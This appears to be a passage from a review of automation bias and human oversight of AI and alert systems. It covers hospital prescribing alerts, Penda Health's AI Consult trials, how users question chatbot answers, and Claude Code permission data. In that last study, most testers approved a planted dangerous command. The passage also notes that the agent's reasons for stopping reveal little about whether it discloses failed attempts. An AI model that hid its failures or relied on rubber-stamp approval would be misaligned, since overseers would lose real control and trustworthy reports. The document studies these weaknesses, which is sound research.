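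Participants were also more likely to correct biased decisions when the researchers attributed them to the algorithm. A benefits office could apply this by training a model on an officer's past decisions and asking the officer to review how the model treats two districts. But an officer who corrects the model's decisions might still decide cases the same way next month. The study also concerned social bias, and an officer might respond differently to evidence of deferring to a machine.

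There is little research on monitoring operators. Okamura and Yamada wrote in 2020 that very few studies had tried to detect poorly calibrated trust, and Fukuchi and Yamada made a similar remark in 2023 about methods for choosing when to show a cue. None of the experiments described here tested whether operators handle a machine's advice better after seeing a record of how they handled its earlier right and wrong advice. The benefits office could test this by giving half its officers a monthly summary of the planted errors they had missed and the correct recommendations they had overturned, then comparing how often the two halves made each kind of mistake over the following months.

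## Observations of warnings in daily use

Most of the experiments described so far were short, and the researchers set the systems to err often enough for the errors to be counted. At work, people see the same warnings for months and usually have other things to do. Records from systems in daily use reflect these conditions, but they seldom include the correct answer, so researchers can rarely tell which accepted outputs were wrong.

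### Prescribing alerts in hospitals

Hospital software often checks a doctor's order against rules about doses and drug interactions, and shows an alert if the order breaks one. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) notes that many studies have found frequent overrides. A common explanation is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts, most of them unimportant, respond to them less and less.

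*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%). The researchers reviewed the medical records for 289 of these overrides and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. Most of those 85 involved patients whose kidney function had dipped or fluctuated temporarily.

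If those 289 overrides were typical, about 2,270 of the 3,221 were mistakes. Even if every alert they accepted was correct, prescribers kept about 72% of the orders they should have changed. This is a rough estimate because the 289 overrides came from only 35 prescribers. By comparison, people in Kokje's face-matching experiment kept 41% of the wrong answers that the AI correctly contradicted.

Forty prescribers received more than 20 kidney alerts each, and they overrode 90.5% of them. The other prescribers overrode 70% on average. Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would differences between patients. A doctor who treats many people with chronic kidney disease gets more alerts and may already have taken the disease into account.

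In another hospital study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, the main problem was irrelevant alerts. The software raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders, about one for every ten. Reviewers found that only 28 of the 382 alerts they examined (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less useful, so the share of relevant alerts across all drugs was probably higher.

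An override rate, like an acceptance rate, therefore doesn't show whether doctors judged the alerts correctly. Doctors who override most alerts could be ignoring good warnings, as they apparently did in the kidney study, or sensibly dismissing bad ones. Neither study removed the low-value alerts to see whether doctors would pay more attention to the rest.

### A second check on clinicians in Nairobi

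Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, removed some low-value alerts while developing AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that early versions raised too many serious alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Filling every gap would have required clinicians to change how they took notes, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept the alert for missing vital signs.

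Clinicians could rate each response from the tool. In the first two weeks, while Penda was still adjusting the alerts, about 13% of the ratings were negative, compared with 4% to 7% in later weeks. This suggests that the adjustments helped, but clinicians rated only an eighth of the responses, and Penda also made the tool faster during the first month.

AI Consult checks the notes whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record. A green tick means it found no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can still leave the decision unchanged.

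From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. The tool ran invisibly for the other clinicians, so the researchers could count the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. When errors are this common, even an imperfect flag has a good chance of being right. The figures come partly from a developer, since OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

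The physicians saw only the notes, which is a more serious limitation. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some may have scored better by recording the same care more fully. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The table shows how often the physicians found an error, depending on the tool's last response about that part of the visit. It includes visits where the clinician could not see the response.

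| Last response | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours distinguished better decisions from worse ones, but a clinician who took a green tick as approval would have missed an error in about a third of treatment plans. For decisions about which tests to order, the colours did not indicate the error rate.

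### What encouragement added

In the first month, when clinicians had received training but no further encouragement, those with the tool already made 17% fewer errors in taking histories and 14% fewer in ordering tests than those without it. They also made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but both differences could be due to chance. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts.

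Penda then appointed experienced colleagues to promote the tool, offered individual coaching, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. Many were surprised by their ranking. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

This feedback resembles the monthly summary suggested for the benefits office, but Penda introduced it along with coaching and public recognition, so nobody can tell how much the feedback contributed. It also counted every unresolved alert against the clinician, even if the alert was wrong, so a clinician could improve the figure by obeying every alert.

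The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the tool would accept.

### Whether patients did better

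Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of these, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Their other responses were also a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek help elsewhere.

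The study found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. One infant with low oxygen died after the tool had raised several red alerts, but the clinician may not have seen them because the alerts did not display reliably early in the rollout.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this with a trial at 16 Penda clinics whose main measure was patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

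WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the trial's result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told the reporter that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

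Experts again gave higher ratings to notes by clinicians who had the tool. The tool did not clearly change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or gave malaria drugs unnecessarily, but few patients in the trial needed either decision. The tool may add only a little time to each visit. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

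A panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases, so it must have disapproved of many cases in which clinicians partly followed the advice, as well as those in which they ignored it.

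These clinicians mostly erred by doing too little about good warnings. The physicians in Pakistan had the opposite problem and did worse when the advice they received contained planted errors.

The tool's successes could depend on how easily a clinician can check its warnings. WEMU describes a clinician who thought a baby with a fever had a cold until a yellow alert advised her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. One success isn't enough to judge how often such alerts are right, but she was able to test this one very quickly.

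### When people question a chatbot

Chatbot users can question an answer by replying to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and users' next messages. The conversations came from a collection of publicly shared chats and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute.

In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these. The rate varied between conversations, and was above 70% in the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such exchanges.

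Expressions of uncertainty made little difference. When the chatbot expressed doubt, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support, and 4% more likely to dispute the answer, than to continue. By a rough calculation, that would raise the share of answers users question by one or two percentage points. In the experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by about six points.

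The effect may be smaller partly because chatbots hedge so often. Grok used phrases that the researchers counted as uncertain in 62% of its answers, so these phrases do little to single out the doubtful ones. The conversations also differ in ways an experiment would control. A chatbot may hedge more on difficult questions, and people may ask more follow-up questions about those whether or not it hedges.

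How people responded to uncertain answers also depended on the task. When they wanted technical help, they were more likely to ask for support and less likely to object. For example, if the chatbot says that a setting might be causing a fault, a natural reply is to ask how to find out.

Users often had little they could check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure may be closer to 21%, because in a small check only two-thirds of the phrases the software detected were real appeals to authority.

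The 28.7% could be too high or too low as a measure of how often people check answers. Biswas and Lin left out answers that received no reply, so someone who copied an answer and closed the window is not counted. Someone who looked up the facts elsewhere and then carried on chatting counts as having accepted the answer. The records also do not show which answers were wrong, so it is unclear whether users questioned the incorrect ones. People who share their chats may also differ from other users.

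### Approving and interrupting coding agents

A coding agent can wait for permission before it acts, which leaves a record of how closely people supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the company's own figures for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

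New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic believes that experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. A user who reviews each action can object by refusing permission, while a user who approves everything automatically can object only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore increase even if people object less overall.

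The most experienced users are also far from typical. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had completed 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that its questions were somewhat related to its uncertainty, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

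The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 11% were to get approval or confirmation. None of the five most common reasons was to report a failed attempt, so the figures give little indication of how often the agent discloses its failures. The figures are also less certain because Claude itself classified the reasons.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Approving 97% of requests could be sensible if nearly all the actions were safe. The figure excludes actions that users had told the agent not to ask about, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

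To see whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits the attention account of automation bias, in which each harmless request makes the next seem less worth reading. But testers who had approved 50 requests may have been the hastiest from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

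Like Skitka's "Verify" prompt, a request that appears before every action does not show which actions are dangerous. A plan gives users more to judge, and they know what they wanted the agent to do. But users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, so the 39% figure does not measure how often they detect errors.

### Differences from the laboratory

The students in Dixon's study responded to nearly every true alarm despite many false ones. By the estimate above, the prescribers in the kidney study heeded at most 28% of the alerts that deserved a response. The students could check a gauge and got immediate feedback, whereas a prescriber may have to reconsider the whole treatment and may never find out that an override harmed a patient.

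Effort could also explain why people in many of the experiments accepted bad advice while clinicians at Penda neglected good warnings. Someone who sees a suggested answer can finish the task by accepting it, whereas a clinician who has already chosen a treatment finishes sooner by ignoring the alert. Both may be choosing the option that takes less work, as Beck's participants seemed to do when objecting meant typing a correction. A hospital could test this by letting some doctors apply the suggested change with one click while requiring others to re-enter the order.

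Few studies connect either kind of behaviour to what happens to patients. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term task performance. About 86% reported a favourable result, on measures ranging from accuracy to whether staff liked the system. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions, four used patients' clinical outcomes to judge whether the system worked.
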